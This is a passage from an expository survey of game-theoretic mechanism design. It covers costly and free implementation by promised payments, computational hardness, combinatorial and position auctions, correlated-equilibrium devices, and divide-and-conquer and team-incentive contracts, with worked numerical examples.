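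Large numbers of players raise a separate problem, because the payoff table becomes enormous. With 20 players and two strategies each, it has 1,048,576 cells. The description is much shorter in a *graphical game*, where each player's payoff depends only on a few neighbours. If each of the 20 players has three neighbours, each needs only 16 payoffs, or 320 in total. Chen and colleagues show that the designer's problem is still NP-hard in graphical games with three neighbours and two strategies per player. In their reduction, some players stand for sets and others for items. Each item player resists the designer unless exactly one of the three neighbouring sets is in use, so the designer again has to find a perfect cover. Chen and colleagues suggest studying networks with two neighbours per player, or tree-shaped networks, next.

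A smaller disagreement is whether the problem has been shown to be NP-complete, meaning both NP-hard and in NP. Deng and colleagues say it has, because anyone can check a given promise schedule quickly. Chen and colleagues reply that the sums in a schedule may be arbitrary real numbers, which might take too long to write down, and that they know of no published proof that rules this out. They expect the problem to be in NP but claim only that it is NP-hard.

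The gap looks small, at least for dominance by single strategies. Instead of a schedule, one could give a list of the surviving strategies and, for each discarded strategy, the survivor meant to dominate it. The promises needed in the cells that can occur are then differences between payoffs in the original table, and take no longer to write down than the table does. Only ties need more care, and only in games where the designer has no unreached cell in which to break them.

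### Trying every assignment

For small games the designer can simply try every way of assigning dominating strategies. The algorithm that Eidenbenz and colleagues give for exact implementation works like this:

1. Promise each player a very large sum for any target strategy in the cells where somebody else leaves the target. These cells will not occur.
2. Take one player and find an undesired strategy of his that nothing yet dominates.
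3. Pick one of his target strategies to dominate it, and raise the promises for that strategy in the target cells by just enough to match the undesired one.
4. Repeat until none of his undesired strategies is left, and go on to the next player.
5. Once all the players are done, note the largest total promise in any target cell. Then go back, try every other choice in step 3, and keep the cheapest result.

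In the coin game, each player has two bets and two coins that could dominate them, which gives four assignments per player and sixteen in all. One costs 2, and each of the other fifteen requires a payment of at least 9 in some cell.

The number of assignments to check grows quickly with the number of players and strategies. If each of two players has four target strategies and six others, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 assignments per player and 16,777,216 pairs. The size of the payoffs hardly affects the amount of computation, so the method is practical when there are few players and strategies.

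Chen and colleagues found a flaw in the algorithm. It checks that target strategies dominate all the others, but not whether one target strategy dominates another. In their counterexample, each player earns 2 from s₁ and 1 from s₂ if the other chooses s₁, and 1 from s₁ and 0 from s₂ if the other chooses s₂. The target lets Player 1 choose either strategy and Player 2 only s₁. Since s₁ already dominates s₂ for both players, the algorithm finds no undesired strategy to remove and returns an exact implementation at zero cost. But Player 1 will never choose s₂, so the implementation is not exact.

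Chen and colleagues' repair works for games they call *equitable*, where, for each player, the others have at least as many strategy combinations outside the target as the player has target strategies. The designer can then give every target strategy its own unreached cell and make it the player's best choice there, so that no other strategy dominates it. These promises cost nothing. Chen and colleagues also simplified the search by working out the promises for each player's assignments separately and then comparing the combinations.

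The condition is stronger than the designer needs. The counterexample is not equitable, because Player 1 has two target strategies and Player 2 has only one strategy outside the target. But if the designer promises Player 1 a payment of 2 for choosing s₂ when Player 2 also chooses s₂, neither of Player 1's strategies dominates the other. Depending on Player 2's choice, s₂ gives Player 1 a payoff of 1 or 2, and s₁ gives 2 or 1 respectively. Player 2 still never chooses s₂, so the designer pays nothing.

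This works in general. Whenever one target strategy is at least as good as another in all the cells that can occur, and better in some, the designer makes the first worse than the second in a single unreached cell. Strategies that tie in all the cells that can occur get equal payoffs in the unreached cell too. One unreached combination per player is therefore enough, however many target strategies he has. Monderer and Tennenholtz had assumed that every player has a strategy outside the target, which always provides such a combination when there are two or more players.

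### Sets that cost nothing

A designer whose promises are believed but who has no money needs to know which sets of outcomes can be achieved for free. Eidenbenz, Oswald and colleagues, in *Mechanism Design by Creditability* (2007), announced a fast way to decide whether a given set is free. Chen and colleagues also expected this zero-budget problem to be easy, until they proved that it is hard.

They also worked out which sets are free if the designer doesn't want to rule out any strategy in the set. For every strategy outside the set, the same player must have a strategy inside it that does at least as well against every combination the others can play within the set. They call such a set a *promise-Nash equilibrium*. If each player has only one strategy in the set, it is an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

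To implement such a set, the designer promises each player a large sum for staying inside it if another player leaves. Each outside strategy then earns no more than some inside strategy if the others stay, and much less if any of them leaves. The players therefore stay inside the set, and the designer pays nothing. The condition is also necessary, because a designer who pays nothing inside the set cannot raise any strategy's payoff there. The four coin outcomes fail the condition because a bet can earn 9 and a coin at most 7. They would meet it if a winning coin paid 9.

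Chen and colleagues suggest reading the set as a code of conduct. If the set contains only the strategies that a moral rule permits, the rule is self-sustaining exactly when the set is a promise-Nash equilibrium. A player who expects everyone else to keep the rule then has no reason to break it.

Their theorem is too strong in applying the condition to any zero-cost implementation of the set, because a target that fails the test can still be free if it contains a smaller set that passes. Suppose the police commander in the story of the two bank robbers wants neither of them to testify, and does not mind whether they stay silent or confess. This set fails the test, because testifying against a silent partner is better than either staying silent or confessing. But the target is still free, because both robbers confessing is a Nash equilibrium, which the commander can bring about without paying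 anything.

The fast test is consistent with the hardness proof because it checks only one given set, by comparing each strategy outside the set with those inside it. It is hard to find a set that passes among the many that a large target contains.

### Limiting what any one player can be paid

Deng and colleagues look for an approximate answer by having the designer minimise the largest payment to any single player instead of the total. This problem is still NP-hard, but it is easier to set up in standard software.

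The largest single payment is never more than the total, and with n players the total is never more than n times the largest payment. A schedule that minimises the largest payment therefore costs at most n times the minimum total. It can cost that much in the two-player coin game, where the largest payment cannot be kept below 2. Paying both players 2 in every target cell meets that limit but costs 4 in total, twice what the designer needs to spend.

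The new objective also makes the promises simple, because once the designer has accepted a cap, paying every player up to it in every outcome that can occur does no harm. The designer then has to find only one amount and choose which strategies to keep. Deng and colleagues write this as a *mixed-integer linear program*, a standard type of optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers.

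Their program gives each strategy a variable that is 1 if the strategy stays and 0 if it is removed. Other variables describe the mixture of remaining strategies that must dominate each strategy. Against every choice the others may still make, the mixture's payoff can fall short of that strategy's payoff by at most the cap. The program drops this requirement for choices that have been ruled out, since a promise there costs nothing.

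They also find that the new problem is easy in *supermodular* games. In these games, each player's strategies are ordered from low to high, and a player gains more from moving up when the others move up, as with buying a telephone. Suppose each player's target strategies form an unbroken range. A strategy below the range is hardest to dominate when everyone else plays as low as the target allows, and a strategy above it is hardest to dominate when everyone else plays as high as the target allows. The strategies in between add no cost, so the designer never needs to leave gaps in the set that stays in play. With ten target strategies for each of two players, this cuts the number of sets to examine from 1,046,529 to 3,025.

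Deng and colleagues tested the program on an ordinary computer, using two-player games with payoffs drawn at random between 0 and 1. It took an average of 0.09 seconds with 10 strategies per player, 9.7 seconds with 40, and 216 seconds with 70. Searching through all subsets of the target with the exact algorithm of Eidenbenz and colleagues took an average of 580 seconds with only nine strategies.

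They then compared costs in 500 games with ten strategies per player, giving each player a separate cap and minimising the sum of the two caps. When only single strategies could dominate, the program's cost was on average 0.77 per cent above that of the full search. When mixtures could dominate as well, it was 0.25 per cent below, because mixtures make some undesired strategies cheaper to remove.

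These results are encouraging, but random payoffs are an easy test. The caps overstate the cost when the designer has to pay different players in different outcomes. In the coin game, the designer has to pay only the winner, but each player needs a cap of 2, so the caps add up to twice the true cost. Random tables will rarely have this pattern, but any real contest with one winner could.

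## Private information and randomised play

The cost calculations so far assume that the designer knows every player's payoffs. In practice players often know things that the designer doesn't, such as what a good on sale is worth to them. Monderer and Tennenholtz call what a player learns a *signal*, and a strategy is then a rule that assigns an action to each signal the player might receive. They attach no probabilities to the signals, so the designer's promises have to work whatever the players have learned.

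### One schedule for two situations

In one of their examples, Player 1 chooses Up or Down and Player 2 chooses Left or Right. Player 1 first receives a private signal, which can be called red or blue. If Player 2 picks Left, Player 1's payoffs are:

| | Signal is red | Signal is blue |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0 | 5 |
| **Down** | 7 | 4 |

The designer wants Player 1 to choose Up on red and Down on blue, and Player 2 to choose Right. If Player 2 chooses Right, these are already Player 1's best choices. The plan is an *ex post equilibrium*, meaning that no player gains by departing from it if no other player does, whatever signals the players receive.

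If the designer could see the signal, this equilibrium would cost nothing to implement, like any other. The designer would promise Player 1 a payment of 7 for playing Up against Left when the signal is red, and 1 for playing Down against Left when it is blue. Player 2 picks Right, so the designer would not have to make either payment.

The designer sees only the action, so the same schedule has to apply to both signals. Let x be the promise for Up against Left, and y the promise for Down against Left. On red, Up must do at least as well as Down, so 0 + x ≥ 7 + y, or x − y ≥ 7. On blue, Down must do at least as well as Up, so 4 + y ≥ 5 + x, or x − y ≤ −1. No pair of promises satisfies both conditions.

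A promise shifts player 1's preference between Up and Down by the same amount whether he sees red or blue. The designer wants him to choose Up on red, but he likes Up much less on red than on blue. Any promise large enough to make him choose Up on red therefore also makes him choose Up on blue.

Asking Player 1 for his signal and offering a separate schedule for each answer would not help, because he would give whichever answer paid more for the action he meant to take. If x is the promise for answering "red" and going Up, and y is the promise for answering "blue" and going Down, the same two inequalities follow.

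With known payoffs, the designer could make this equilibrium dominant for free, but here no payment is enough. The example depends on Player 1 having the same two actions whichever signal he receives. If the actions differed, his choice would reveal the signal, and the designer could write separate promises for the two cases. A buyer with a fixed budget who doesn't know the sellers' costs has a related problem.

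### Auctions for bundles of goods

Private information does not always rule out free implementation. Monderer and Tennenholtz's main positive result concerns the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction, or VCG auction, which economists use to sell several goods at once. Each buyer reports a value for every bundle of goods. The auctioneer chooses the allocation with the highest total reported value, and each buyer pays the loss that his presence causes the others. (The general form adds a charge or rebate that depends only on the other buyers' reports.)

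Suppose that two goods, a and b, are for sale, and three buyers value them like this:

| | a alone | b alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Buyer 1** | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| **Buyer 2** | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| **Buyer 3** | 0 | 3 | 3 |

If all the buyers report truthfully, Buyer 2 gets a and Buyer 3 gets b, for a total value of 9. Without Buyer 2, the others could have had 8, and with him they have 3, so he pays 8 − 3 = 5. By the same calculation, Buyer 3 pays 8 − 6 = 2.

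Truthful reporting is a dominant strategy. A buyer's gain equals the true value of his own bundle, plus the value that the others report for theirs, minus the value that the others could have had without him. His report does not affect the last term. The auctioneer maximises the sum of the first two terms as reported, so if the buyer reports truthfully, the auctioneer maximises his gain.

The drawback is the length of the reports, since with 20 goods a bidder must value 1,048,575 bundles. Tennenholtz (2007), in *Ex-Post Equilibria in Combinatorial Auctions*, argues that this prevents real bidders from following the dominant strategy, and that they may settle on an equilibrium that requires less communication.

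In the simplest one, every buyer bids only for all the goods together. If the others do this, a buyer gains nothing by bidding for a single good, because nobody else bids for the rest and he pays as much as for all of them. In the example, Buyer 1 gets both goods and pays 6, the next highest bid. Each buyer reports one number instead of three, but the total value falls from 9 to 8 and the seller's revenue from 7 to 6.

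In a *bundling equilibrium*, the buyers share a list of bundles. Each reports his true values for the listed bundles and, for any other bundle, his value for the best listed bundle it contains. Holzman, Kfir-Dahav and colleagues (2001), in *Bundling Equilibrium in Combinatorial Auctions*, worked out which lists produce an equilibrium whatever the buyers' values. If a bundle is on the list, the bundle of all the remaining goods must be too. If two bundles on the list have no good in common, the two combined must be on it as well.

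They give an example of a list that fails. There are four goods, and the list contains the bundles a, d, bcd, abc and abcd, but not ad. Suppose one buyer wants a, another wants d, and a third wants b and c together, each valuing what he wants at 1. If the third buyer keeps to the list, he has to ask for bcd or abc. He then displaces one of the others and pays 1, so he gains nothing. If he bids for bc alone, he gets it free and gains 1.

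A designer can keep reports short by dividing the goods into packages and listing every combination of packages. With 20 goods in four packages, each buyer reports only 15 numbers. Splitting the packages further lengthens the reports but never lowers the total value.

### Why frugality matters

Suppose an outside designer wants the buyers to follow a particular bundling equilibrium. The designer sees the reports but not the true values, so cannot tell whether a report is honest, but can tell whether it keeps to the list, because such a report never gives a bundle a higher value than the best listed bundle inside it.

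Monderer and Tennenholtz therefore promise each buyer a large sum if his own report keeps to the list and at least one other buyer's does not. If all values are below some limit M, a promise of 2M + 1 is enough, because a buyer's payoff from the auction alone can never vary by more than 2M. When everyone keeps to the list, the designer owes nothing. With ten buyers and values below 100, each promise is 201. At most nine buyers can qualify for it, so the most the designer could owe is 1,809.

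These promises keep buyers on the list, but a buyer could still lie about the values of listed bundles. In a *frugal* auction he has no reason to. An auction is frugal if it never gives a buyer goods that add nothing to his reported value, and leaves them with the seller instead. (In *Frugal Mechanism Design via Spectral Techniques*, as in much other work, frugality instead concerns how much a buyer of services has to pay.)

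A buyer who keeps to the list in a frugal auction always receives a listed bundle or nothing. If the buyer reports the true value of every listed bundle, the auctioneer maximises the buyer's gain as in the truthful case, whatever the other buyers report. Honest reporting on the list is therefore dominant once the promises are in place, and every bundling equilibrium of a frugal VCG auction has a zero-cost implementation.

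Monderer and Tennenholtz use four goods to show what goes wrong in other auctions. The list contains ab, cd and abcd. Buyer 1 values ab at 1 and abc at 1.1. If Buyer 2 departs from the list and reports a value of 1 for any bundle containing d, c adds nothing to either buyer's reported value, and an auctioneer who is not frugal may give it to either of them. The auctioneer could have a rule that gives c to Buyer 2 if Buyer 1 reports honestly, and to Buyer 1 if he reports, say, that ab is worth 2. Buyer 1 pays nothing in either case, so he gets 1.1 by lying, compared with 1 by reporting honestly.

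Better promises could not fix this. Let x be the promise to Buyer 1 for reporting 1 for ab, and y the promise for reporting 2, when Buyer 2 reports as above. To keep this buyer honest, 1 + x must be at least 1.1 + y. But a buyer in his place might instead value ab at 2 and have no use for c. He gets 2 from the auction whichever report he makes, so he is honest only if y is at least x. These two conditions contradict each other, as with Up and Down.

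The designer can choose any bundling equilibrium of a frugal auction, including a bad one. In the example with two goods, an outsider who wanted to help Buyer 1 could have everyone bid only for the pair. This would cost the outsider nothing, but the seller would lose 1 and the goods would go to a buyer who values them less.

### Recommendations in place of coin flips

Randomised play is also hard for a designer to observe. In matching pennies without the bets, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads or tails at random. A designer who sees heads cannot tell whether the player flipped a coin or always shows heads. Monderer and Tennenholtz's first proof that randomised equilibria are free to implement assumes the designer can see how a player chooses, for instance by reading the program that makes the choice.

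They remove this assumption by having the designer do the randomising, with what they call an *implementation device*:

1. The designer announces a probability for each outcome and a schedule of promises.
2. The designer secretly draws an outcome with these probabilities.
3. The designer privately recommends to each player his own part in that outcome.
4. If everyone obeys, the designer pays nothing. If some players disobey, the designer pays a large sum to each player who obeyed while somebody else did not.

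Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that, in a finite game where every player has at least two actions, this method can implement any *correlated equilibrium* at zero cost. Robert Aumann introduced the concept in 1974. A correlated equilibrium is a set of probabilities under which each player does best to follow his recommendation if he expects the others to follow theirs. Ordinary and randomised equilibria are special cases.

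Take a standard game in which each of two players can be careful or bold:

| | Player 2 is careful | Player 2 is bold |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 is careful** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Player 1 is bold** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Both players being careful is not an equilibrium, because either could get 7 by being bold. Guaranteeing that both are careful would cost 1 per player, or 2 in total. Instead, the designer can draw one of three outcomes with equal probability: both careful, only Player 1 bold, or only Player 2 bold.

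A player who is told to be bold knows that the other has been told to be careful, so he gets 7 by obeying and 6 otherwise. If he is told to be careful, the other is equally likely to have been told to be bold or careful. Obeying then gives him 2 or 6, an average of 4, while being bold gives him 0 or 7, an average of 3.5. Each player therefore does best to obey if the other does, and each gets 5 on average. Without private recommendations, the best they could do in equilibrium is 4.67 each, by choosing at random.

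The recommendations have to be private. A player who knew that both had received "careful" would be bold.

Obeying must also be the best choice for a player who doubts that the other will obey, and a promise of 2 is enough to ensure this. If Player 1 is told to be bold and Player 2 is bold regardless, Player 1 gets 0 by obeying and could get 2 by being careful, so the promise makes up the difference. If Player 1 is told to be careful and expects Player 2 to be careful regardless, being bold would bring him 1 more. But Player 2 will have disobeyed half the time, so the promise is worth 1 on average, which offsets that gain. In all other cases Player 1 already does better by obeying. The exposure is 2, because the designer never owes both players at once, and the realised payment is zero.

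Monderer and Tennenholtz set the general promise at 2M + 1, where no payoff is larger than M or smaller than −M. This is too little in some games. In matching pennies with a stake of 1, the promise is 3. Suppose the player who wants the coins to match is told to show heads and expects the other to show tails whatever happens. If he obeys, he loses 1 for certain and collects 3 half the time, an average gain of 0.5, but he would win 1 by showing tails. He needs a promise of at least 4 to obey. A promise of 4M + 1 is enough in every game, so the theorem still holds, but the designer may need almost twice the reserves.

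Only correlated equilibria are free in this way. If the designer pays nothing when everyone obeys, obeying must already be each player's best choice when the others obey, which is the definition of a correlated equilibrium. Recommendations therefore do not make cooperation free in the prisoner's dilemma.

These devices also require more of the players than simple promises do. To see that "careful" is the better choice, a player has to believe the announced probabilities and weigh his payoffs by them. Obeying may no longer be dominant for a player who cares about the worst case or suspects that the designer has rigged the draw. Recommendations can also steer players who learn over repeated rounds, and these players need not reason about probabilities in this way.

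### Bidding on behalf of advertisers

*Mediators in position auctions* (Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2009) studies advertising auctions with an outsider who promises no money. Deng and colleagues nevertheless cite it as the extension of k-implementation to private information. The outsider, called a *mediator*, is a trusted party that plays on behalf of anyone who asks it to. Players who use the mediator tell it their private information, and the others play directly.

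Search engines sell advertising positions by auction. The highest bidder gets the position with the most clicks, the next highest bidder gets the next position, and so on. Under the common *next-price* rule, each advertiser pays, per click, the bid of the advertiser just below. Suppose the top position brings 100 clicks and the second brings 80, and three advertisers value a click at 10, 8 and 4. If they bid these values, the first advertiser pays 8 per click and gains 100 × (10 − 8) = 200. By bidding 5, he would get the second position at 4 per click and gain 80 × (10 − 4) = 480, so honest bidding is not an equilibrium.

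The mediator aims for the result of a VCG auction. The top advertiser takes 20 clicks worth 8 each from the second advertiser and 80 clicks worth 4 each from the last, so he should pay 480, or 4.80 per click. The second advertiser takes 80 clicks worth 4 each from the last, so he should pay 4 per click.

If all three use the mediator, it bids 5, 4.80 and 4 for them, and the next-price rule produces exactly these prices. If one of them bids directly, the mediator bids the full values of the other two. The first advertiser gains 100 × 5.20 = 520 by using the mediator. If he bids directly, he faces bids of 8 and 4, and can gain only 200 in the top position or 480 in the lower one. Neither of the other two can gain by leaving, so honest use of the mediator is an ex post equilibrium. The higher bids that a defector faces provide the incentive that promised payments provide in k-implementation.

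The result is weaker than dominance. If the second advertiser bids 8 directly, the mediator bids 10 for the first, who gains only 200 and would have done better to bid 5 himself. However, an advertiser who uses the mediator honestly can never lose money, because under the next-price rule he never pays more than his value. Ashlagi and colleagues require this protection because a mediator could otherwise deter defectors with bids that its clients could not afford.

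They show that such a mediator exists whenever the price of a position depends only on the bids for lower positions, raising a bid never lowers a price, and for any values the advertisers have, some set of bids produces the VCG result. If any one of these conditions is dropped, some auctions have no such mediator. For example, suppose the top advertiser pays a quarter of his own bid, which breaks the first condition. The top position brings 2 clicks and the other brings 1, and the advertisers' values are 12, 10 and 8. The advertiser with value 10 should get the lower position at a price of 8, a gain of 2. But the mediator cannot safely bid more than 12 for the others, so this advertiser can bid 13 directly, pay 3.25 per click and gain 13.50.

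Ties also cause trouble in auctions where advertisers pay their own bids. If there are two positions and the values are 10, 5 and 5, the VCG price is 5 in both positions. Both winners must then bid exactly 5, and the tie-breaking rule may give the top position to the one with the lower value. No mediator can prevent this if the auctioneer breaks ties by a fixed order or at random. If the earlier bid wins, which is the usual rule in practice, the mediator can prevent it by submitting the higher-value advertiser's bid first.

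*Robust Mediators in Large Games* (2015) extends the approach to large games in general. Its mediator collects reports and recommends actions to those who opt in. It lets players with private information reach, as an ex post equilibrium, an equilibrium outcome of the game with complete information. Again, there are no payments.

In *Implementation with Interdependent Valuations*, McLean and Postlewaite (2002) study cases where one person's information affects what a good is worth to others, as with a geological survey of an oil field. VCG payments may then no longer make people report honestly. They show that small changes to the payments restore honesty if each person's information matters little given what the others know. Honest reporting is then approximately an ex post equilibrium, and the total extra payment needed falls towards zero as they replicate the group of participants. Their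 designer can rewrite the payment rule itself, unlike the designer in k-implementation.

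## Payments that depend only on a player's own action or on the joint result

A designer can implement an equilibrium at no cost only by paying each player according to what the others do. In the congestion game, the promise to Player 1 covered only the case in which Player 2 also picked the fast provider, which never happened. Many designers cannot make such a promise. An employer may have no right to tie one person's wage to another's attendance, and a client may see only whether the finished product works. These designers can often still make the target an equilibrium for little or nothing, but bad equilibria may remain, and removing them requires actual payments.

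### One project, three costs

Ten players each decide whether to join a project. If all ten join, each gains 1. If anybody stays out, the project fails and everyone who joined loses 2. A player who stays out always gets 0.

Everybody joining and nobody joining are both equilibria, because a player who leaves when all the others join gives up 1, and a player who joins alone loses 2. A designer who trusts the players to reach the better equilibrium pays nothing. But joining is worthwhile only if the chance that all nine others join is above two thirds. If each joins independently with a probability of 95 per cent, that chance is only 63 per cent, so it is better to stay out.

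Suppose the designer wants a *unique implementation*, in which the target is the only equilibrium, but can pay a player only for his own action. If two players both have offers below 2, there is an equilibrium in which both stay out, because a player who joins while the other stays out loses 2 and is paid less than that. So at least nine players need offers of 2 (plus a cent each to break ties). The tenth needs nothing, because he can see that the other nine will join. The designer actually pays the total of 18, because all nine join and collect.

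A designer who sees everyone's action and can pay accordingly promises to pay 2 to each player who joins, provided somebody else stays out. Joining then gives a player 1 if everyone joins and 0 otherwise, so it dominates staying out. Everyone joins and the designer pays nothing, but must hold a reserve of 18 to back the promises.

| What the designer does | Offer | Realised payment |
|---|---|---|
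| Trusts the players to find the good equilibrium | None | 0 |
| Pays for a player's own action | 2 for joining, to nine players | 18 |
| Pays according to everyone's actions | 2 to each player who joins, if anybody stays out | 0 |

The *price of uniqueness* is the lowest cost of making the target the only equilibrium minus the lowest cost of making it one equilibrium among several. With payments for own actions it is 18 here, more than the 10 that the players gain from the project. The payments insure nine players against the others' absence, and the nine keep the money even though everybody turns up.

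The total of 18 also assumes that the tenth player works out what the other nine will do. If the designer assumes only that players avoid dominated strategies, as Monderer and Tennenholtz do, all ten players need 2 and the total is 20.

A designer who sees only whether the project succeeded cannot achieve unique implementation, however large the payments. A player who expects somebody else to stay out also expects the project to fail whatever he does. His payment is then the same whether or not he joins, but joining costs him 2, so he stays out.

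Working in active systems theory, a research tradition from Moscow, Novikov and Tsvetkov proved a general result about payments that depend on everyone's actions. According to *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), their scheme gives a group of agents a single equilibrium in dominant strategies, treats them all alike and needs only arbitrarily small bonuses. If each agent's reward depends only on their own action, the target is still guaranteed to be an equilibrium, but further conditions are needed to make it the only one.

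### Divide and conquer

Segal's *Contracting with Externalities* is mainly about offers in which each person's terms depend only on his own decision, though its footnote on takeover bids uses promises that cost nothing. One party, the principal, offers each of many agents a trade and a payment, and each agent accepts or refuses. Segal assumes that the agents reach the equilibrium the principal likes best. Each agent must then get at least what he would get by refusing while everybody else accepts, so the total payment is the sum of what each agent would gain by refusing alone. Monderer and Tennenholtz's formula for a single outcome is the same, except that Segal's principal can charge an agent who would lose by refusing.

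The principal has to match what agents get by refusing, which gives her a reason to trade an amount that does not maximise everyone's total gain. When a capable raider buys up a company, the shares that others keep rise in value, so refusing to sell is attractive and the raider may buy too few shares. When a monopolist signs customers to exclusive contracts, those who refuse suffer from the lack of competition, so they have little to gain by refusing and the monopolist may sign up too many.

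In *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, Segal (2003) asked what happens if the principal cannot choose the equilibrium, and what happens if she must make everyone the same offer. The answers depend on whether an agent becomes more or less eager to accept when others accept.

If a player becomes less eager to take the target action when others take it, making the target the unique equilibrium costs nothing extra (Halac 2024, *Contracting for Coordination*). In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the temptation to defect is greatest when the other player cooperates, so the payment of 2 that each player needs in that case is also enough when the other defects.

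Suppose each agent becomes more eager to accept as others accept, as in the ten-player project. The cheapest scheme that leaves universal acceptance as the only equilibrium then puts the agents in an order. The principal pays each agent just enough that he would accept if everybody before him accepted and everybody after him refused. Economists call this *divide and conquer*. The agents all decide at the same time, and the order only determines the size of each offer.

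In the telephone example, each other owner adds 1 to the value of a telephone. The first of the ten people in the order cannot count on any other owner, so he needs a payment of 5, the full price. The second can count on one other owner and needs 4, and the next three need 3, 2 and 1. From the sixth person on, a cent is enough, because five other owners already make a telephone worth its price. The payments total about 15. Rohlfs's discount for early adopters is a scheme of this kind.

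Divide and conquer works because the first person buys regardless of what the others do, the second buys knowing that the first will, and so on. No cheaper scheme can make everyone buying the only equilibrium. Under any scheme that does so, the outcome in which nobody buys is not an equilibrium, so somebody must be willing to buy alone. Once he buys, the new outcome is not an equilibrium either, and he has no reason to go back, so somebody else must be willing to buy. Repeating this until all ten have bought puts them in an order, and each has an offer at least as large as divide and conquer would give him in that order.

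A principal who had to treat everyone the same would need to offer each of the ten players 5, the amount needed to persuade the first buyer, for a total of 50 instead of 15. The saving comes entirely from treating identical people differently. Any of the ten could be first, and whoever is first gets 5 while another player gets a cent for the same purchase.

If the players differ, the order affects the cost. In the congestion game, paying Player 1 to pick Fast costs 1, and Player 2 then picks Slow without being paid, while starting with Player 2 costs 4. Chan shows in *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts* that, for a large class of games in which each player has a numerical weight, the best order starts with the lowest weight. This scheme stays optimal even if the principal is somewhat less pessimistic than Segal's about which equilibrium the players will reach.

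The price of uniqueness is higher for a seller who can also charge customers. If everybody expects everybody to buy, the telephone company can charge each of the ten customers 4 above the price of 5, for a gain of 40. With divide and conquer, it pays the first five a total of 15, charges the last four an extra 1, 2, 3 and 4, and loses 5. The difference, 45, is the price of uniqueness.

Divide and conquer can also bring about a bad outcome at a profit. Segal's exclusive contracts are an example, shown here with made-up numbers. A monopolist earns 6 from each of ten buyers. A cheaper rival will enter the market if at least six buyers are free to deal with it, and each free buyer would then gain 10. The monopolist offers five buyers slightly more than 10 each to sign an exclusive contract, which they accept whatever the others do. The other five are too few to attract the rival, so they sign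 for next to nothing. The monopolist pays about 50 in total and keeps its earnings of 60, while the buyers together give up gains of 100 in return for the 50.

Segal also lets the principal make each agent's terms depend on the other agents' answers. The principal can then achieve the outcome with the largest total gain and threaten anyone who refuses with the harshest treatment available. This advantage fades as the number of agents grows if some answers get lost.

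### When the designer sees only success or failure

*Incentives and Discrimination* (Winter 2003, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2004) studies a team of agents who each choose privately whether to work or shirk. The principal sees only whether the project succeeds and pays each agent a bonus if it does. Unlike in the ten-player project, each agent's work makes success more likely, whatever the others do.

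Let p(i) be the chance of success if i agents work, and c the cost of working. If i − 1 others work, an agent who joins them raises the chance from p(i − 1) to p(i). A bonus b is then worth b × [p(i) − p(i − 1)] more to him if he works, and this must cover c. The smallest sufficient bonus is

c / [p(i) − p(i − 1)].

Suppose a project has two agents, working costs each of them 1, and the chance of success is 0.1 if neither works, 0.4 if one does and 1 if both do. If each agent expects the other to work, his own work raises the chance of success by 0.6, so a bonus of 1/0.6 = 5/3 for success is enough to make working worthwhile. Both work, the project is certain to succeed, and the principal pays 10/3 in total. But under the same bonuses there is also an equilibrium in which both shirk, because an agent whose colleague shirks raises the chance of success by only 0.3 if he works, which is worth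 0.5 to him and costs 1.

To rule this out, the principal has to give one agent a bonus of 1/0.3 = 10/3, which makes working worthwhile even if his colleague shirks. The colleague can then count on him to work, and so works for a bonus of 5/3. The total is 5, so the price of uniqueness is 5/3. After the cost of effort, one agent is left with 7/3 and the other with 2/3, although they do the same work and have the same abilities.

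Winter proves that the bonuses must all differ exactly when each additional worker adds more to the chance of success than the one before. If instead the chance of success is 0.1 when neither agent works, 0.7 when one does and 1 when both do, an agent adds 0.6 when his colleague shirks and 0.3 when he works. A bonus of 10/3 then makes each agent work whatever his colleague does, and the principal pays nothing extra to make working the only equilibrium.

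Tiny differences in agents' costs of effort can produce large differences in their pay. In an example from Winter's 2024 lecture slides, a project has three tasks, one for each agent, and an agent who shirks still completes his task half the time. The agents' costs of effort are 1, 1.00001 and 1.00002, and their bonuses are 8, 4.00004 and 2.00004. The first agent's bonus is about twice the second's, although his cost is only one part in a hundred thousand lower. The first bonus in the order is eight times the agent's cost, so the principal pays least by putting the agent with the lowest cost first.

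The premium exists because the agents cannot agree on what to do. Winter also considers the case in which they can, where an outcome is stable only if no group would gain by changing strategies together. Equal bonuses of 5/3 are then enough, because each agent gets 1/6 on average if both shirk and 2/3 if both work.

The principal can also save money by letting one agent watch the other. If the second agent sees whether the first has worked and has a bonus of 5/3, he will work only if the first did. The first agent's choice therefore determines whether the chance of success is 1 or 0.1, and a bonus of 1/0.9 = 10/9 makes him work. The total is 25/9, about 2.78, which is less than the principal pays when the agents choose simultaneously, even if she can choose the equilibrium. If one person could do both tasks, 20/9 would be enough.

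Halac describes a similar model of fundraising, developed with Kremer and Winter. A firm needs capital from two investors, one with 10 and one with 20, who could otherwise earn a safe 10 per cent. The project's chance of success is the amount raised divided by 30, and the firm can pay a return only if it succeeds. If each investor expects the other to invest, a return of 10 per cent is enough and costs the firm 3. To be sure that both invest, the firm promises the large investor 15 per cent, which makes him invest even if the small one does not, and the small one 10 per cent, for a total cost of 4. Making the small investor willing to invest alone instead would take a return of 30 per cent and raise the total cost to 5. The large investor gets the better return because he depends less on the other's money.

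### Hiding the order

In Winter's model, the principal announces all the bonuses publicly. *Rank Uncertainty in Organizations* (Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport, 2021) shows that she can save money by telling each agent only his own bonus.

In the example with chances 0.1, 0.4 and 1, the principal could draw lots and offer Agent 1 either 10/3 or 5/3, each with probability one half. Agent 2 does not see the result. He knows that Agent 1 will work if offered 10/3, so the chance that Agent 1 works is at least one half. On average, Agent 2 therefore adds at least 0.45 to the chance of success by working, and a bonus of 1/0.45 = 20/9 is enough. Once Agent 1 knows that Agent 2 will work, he works for 5/3 too. The expected total is 2.5 + 2.22 = 4.72, down from 5.

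It pays to keep both agents in the dark. Halac and colleagues do this with numbered offers:

1. The principal secretly draws a number between 1 and, say, 100, and gives it to one of the agents, chosen at random.
2. The other agent gets the next number up. Neither knows which of them has the lower number.
3. An agent with number 1 gets a bonus of 10/3, an agent with number 101 gets 5/3, and an agent with any other number gets 20/9.

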